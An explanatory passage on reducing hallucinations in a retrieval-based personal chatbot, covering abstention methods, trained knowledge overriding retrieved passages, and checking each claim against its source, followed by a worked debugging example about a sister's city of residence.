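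That result seems to count against training on examples without an answer, which worked well for Fang and colleagues. The mixture of examples probably explains the difference. Only 44% of the HotpotQA examples had sufficient text, so about 1,120 of the 2,000 did not. The researchers relabelled 400 of these and left the true answers on the other 720 or so. The adapter was therefore trained on more examples of answering without support than of declining. Fang and colleagues paired the questions about unrecorded details with refusals, which is the safer design for Ines's chatbot. Joren and colleagues also note that training was unstable, with results varying widely between checkpoints.

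Their more successful remedy leaves the model alone and decides afterwards whether to show its answer. A second model labels the text as sufficient (1) or not (0), and the first rates its confidence in its own answer. A small formula combines the two:

estimated chance of a wrong answer = σ(b + w₁ × confidence + w₂ × sufficiency)

Here σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the researchers fit b, w₁ and w₂ to earlier answers. The system abstains when the estimate is above a chosen threshold. Compared with using confidence alone, this method raised the share of correct answers among the answers it showed by 2% to 10% in the better cases, but made no difference for Gemma on Musique.

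Under a simpler rule, the model would abstain whenever the text is insufficient. Joren and colleagues reject this rule because leading models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly on standard tests, often from what they had learned in pretraining. A model has no such knowledge of Ines's private life, so her chatbot would lose far fewer correct answers under the rule. An instruction to abstain is even easier to add, but Deng's retrieval system, which had one, also missed most of the presence questions.

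Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*, filter the passages instead. Llama 3.1 8B grades each one against the question and discards those that are not relevant enough. If none remains, the software searches a wider set of sources and declines to answer once it has tried them all. The researchers found that the system still tended to answer questions that rested on a false premise. For example, "What is her brother's name?" has a false premise if Ines has no brother, but a message about a colleague's brother could well pass a relevance filter.

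### Weights that override the passage

A model can also have the right passage in its prompt and still give a different answer that it learned in training. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) tested this with passages that contradict well-known facts. In one passage, the Afghan government moves the capital from Kabul to Herat after an earthquake in 2030. The researchers asked the model for the capital and counted how often it gave the passage's answer.

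They fine-tuned three models of about 7 billion parameters on general collections of instructions and responses, mostly with rank-128 LoRA adapters, and repeated the test every 50 updates. Llama 2 7B followed the passage about 30% of the time before training. This rose to 60% early on, then fell to around 35% as training continued. Scores on standard tests kept improving, so a developer who watched only those would have missed the decline. Full fine-tuning produced the same rise and fall.

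The explanation rests on two kinds of training example. Some can't be answered without the passage, such as a question about what instrument an unknown Emmy played. Others give a passage that the model hardly needs, such as one saying that Einstein played the violin. Training on an example pushes the model in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability it already gives the right answer. With some illustrative figures, the push changes direction like this:

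| Stage of training | Emmy: p | Push towards the passage | Einstein: p | Push towards stored knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Later | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

At the start, the model gains most by learning to read the passage. Once it can do that, the examples about Emmy have little left to teach, and the model lowers its remaining loss on Einstein by using what it already knows. Goyal and colleagues prove that this happens in a simplified network with one attention layer. They track the ratio

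R = p(Herat) / (p(Herat) + p(Kabul))

which rises after the first training step and falls after the next.

Their experiments on larger models support the account. Removing training examples that mentioned countries or capitals did not stop the decline, so the models were not just memorising competing facts. Training only on examples with a passage did not stop it either. But when the researchers dropped the quarter of examples whose answers were easiest to predict without the passage, the decline almost disappeared. Scores on the standard tests were lower after this filtering.

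The base model has no stored answer about Ines that could conflict with her messages, but training an adapter on her facts creates one. If the model has learned "Sheffield", it can give that answer even when the retrieved passage says "Leeds". The proof also shows that training the chatbot to read passages can make it memorise the link between a name and its answer, which turns an example like Emmy's into one like Einstein's. Twenty passes over the same questions about Ines could therefore teach the model to answer without using the passages. Training on examples from many different people, each seen only once or twice, should carry less of this risk.

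According to *CoRect* (2026), a model's early layers reflect the retrieved text, but some of the later feed-forward layers then overwrite it with stored knowledge. Tan and colleagues' adapters also stored the most per weight in feed-forward layers. A retrieved passage might therefore be less able to correct an adapter placed there to improve recall, although no experiment described here tests this. Back and colleagues found that adapters and retrieved text can work well together, but theirs came from the same documents and so were unlikely to conflict.

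How common the problem is depends on the model and the test. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single contradicting document in at least 94% of cases, even for facts they knew firmly. The same paper cites Cheng and colleagues (2024), who found the opposite error. In more than 60% of cases, models abandoned an answer they had learned when the prompt included an unrelated passage. Putting five of Ines's messages before a question about who wrote *Middlemarch* might therefore be enough to stop a model from answering George Eliot, with or without an adapter.

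Telling the model to use the passage has varying effects. Goyal and colleagues added an instruction to answer only from the supplied text, but reliance on the passage still fell in much the same way as training went on. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) compares several remedies on ConFiQA, whose passages directly contradict known facts, and FaithEval, whose passages lead to a conflicting conclusion through a chain of reasoning. The figures are the share of answers that exactly matched the one the passage supports.

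| Method | ConFiQA, Llama-3.1-8B | ConFiQA, Qwen3-8B | FaithEval, Llama-3.1-8B | FaithEval, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage only | 49.0% | 64.2% | 53.1% | 23.8% |
| Passage with an instruction prompt | 67.4% | 69.2% | 15.1% | 13.9% |
| ProbeRAG | 91.7% | 94.3% | 64.4% | 61.6% |

The instruction improved results on direct contradictions but made them much worse on the reasoning test. ProbeRAG, the paper's own method, splits the passages into single statements and uses a small classifier on the model's hidden states to find those that conflict with the model's stored knowledge. It then trains the model to attend more to those statements, though too much attention to them made the answers worse again.

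Training on altered facts alone is less dependable. When Goyal and colleagues added such examples to a general training set, the model followed altered biographies more often but did no better at altering famous quotations on request. Its accuracy on SQuAD, an ordinary reading test, fell from 76% to 62%.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, also found that models can become worse at using supplied text after general instruction fine-tuning. The 2024 version of their paper reports that few examples in three common training sets depend on supplied text, and that marking those examples during training improved performance on reading tasks.

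All these remedies make a model follow its retrieved passages more closely, including false ones. If Ines's notes wrongly list Daniel as her brother, a chatbot that reliably repeats what it retrieves will repeat that error.

### Claims that no passage supports

An answer can take the right fact from a passage and still contain inventions. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, collected 3,224 answers that three models wrote with reference text in the prompt. The models were Gemma-7b, Mixtral 8x7b and a commercial model from 2024 with more than 150 billion parameters. Human annotators compared each sentence with the text and marked it as unfaithful if the text contradicted its claim or did not mention it.

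The collection classes 35% of the answers as hallucinated. This rate reflects how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted many errors to study, so they kept only questions on which the commercial model's answer shared almost no wording with the reference answer. That filter may also favour long answers, which have more room for unsupported sentences. In an older collection, RAGTruth, the figure is 29% for 989 answers to questions from web searches. Its models are also older, so neither number shows how often a current model would hallucinate with Ines's messages.

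The obvious remedy is to check each claim against the passages, and Haque and colleagues built this check into their system. Llama 3.1 8B answers from the filtered passages, then splits its answer into single claims. The system scores how well the passages support these claims and shows the user the answer if the score reaches a threshold, for example 70. Otherwise, it searches again or declines to answer.

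On 650 questions from five test sets, average scores for how well evidence supported the factual answers ranged from 78.8% to 86.4% across the sets. A separate judge model chose the system's answers over those of its underlying model alone in up to 83.7% of cases. The unaided model had no retrieved passages, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of checking claims from that of retrieval.

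A threshold on the whole answer can also let invented claims through. If the score is an average, an answer with seven supported claims and three invented ones would just reach a threshold of 70. For a chatbot about a real person, deleting each unsupported claim would be safer, even if the rest of the answer passes.

The system would also be risky for Ines because, to save time, it first answers from the model's weights and skips the search if the model seems confident enough. In Deng's test, Llama was highly confident in its adapter's answers, whether or not they were right. With such an adapter, the system would often show Ines an invented brother without searching her messages.

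Automatic checks are also weaker than some tests suggest. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues trained a detector on HaluEval, a dataset whose false answers were written by a model on request. The detector achieved an F1 score of 99.6%. Detectors trained in the same way scored only 66% to 69% on collections of errors that models had made without being asked to. Asking a language model to judge the answer worked about as well as more elaborate methods. A developer should therefore test a claim checker on mistakes the chatbot has made in use, because errors written for a test are much easier to spot.

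### Where does Ines's sister live?

Suppose Ines's sister, Clara, moved from York to Hull in March 2024. Ines mentioned both cities in her messages. A friend asks the chatbot where Ines's sister lives, and the developer logs the stored notes, the retrieved passages and the answer.

The chatbot might answer "York" because the software never updated its notes. In that case, the latest note in the log about Clara's location is from 2022 and places her in York. The model has read the note correctly, and a claim checker that compares the answer with the notes will find no error. The developer needs to keep the original message from March because only that message shows the mistake.

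The chatbot might instead answer "Bristol". This time the notes correctly place Clara in Hull, but they use her name and never the word "sister", so the search returns five passages about other people's sisters, one of whom lives in Bristol. Checking whether these passages are sufficient to answer the question should lead the chatbot to abstain. A second search for "Clara" would find the answer.

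The model can also answer "York" when the passage about Hull is at the top of the prompt. In that case the town probably came from the adapter, which learned it from two years of older messages. The developer can test this by asking again with the adapter switched off. If the answer changes to "Hull", neither the notes nor the search needs correcting.

Finally, the chatbot might reply that Clara lives in Hull, where she works as a nurse and has two small boys. The town is in the passage, but the job and the children are not. Checking the answer only for the correct town would count it as right. If the answer is split into claims, the log shows one supported claim and two with no source, and the chatbot can send only the supported one.
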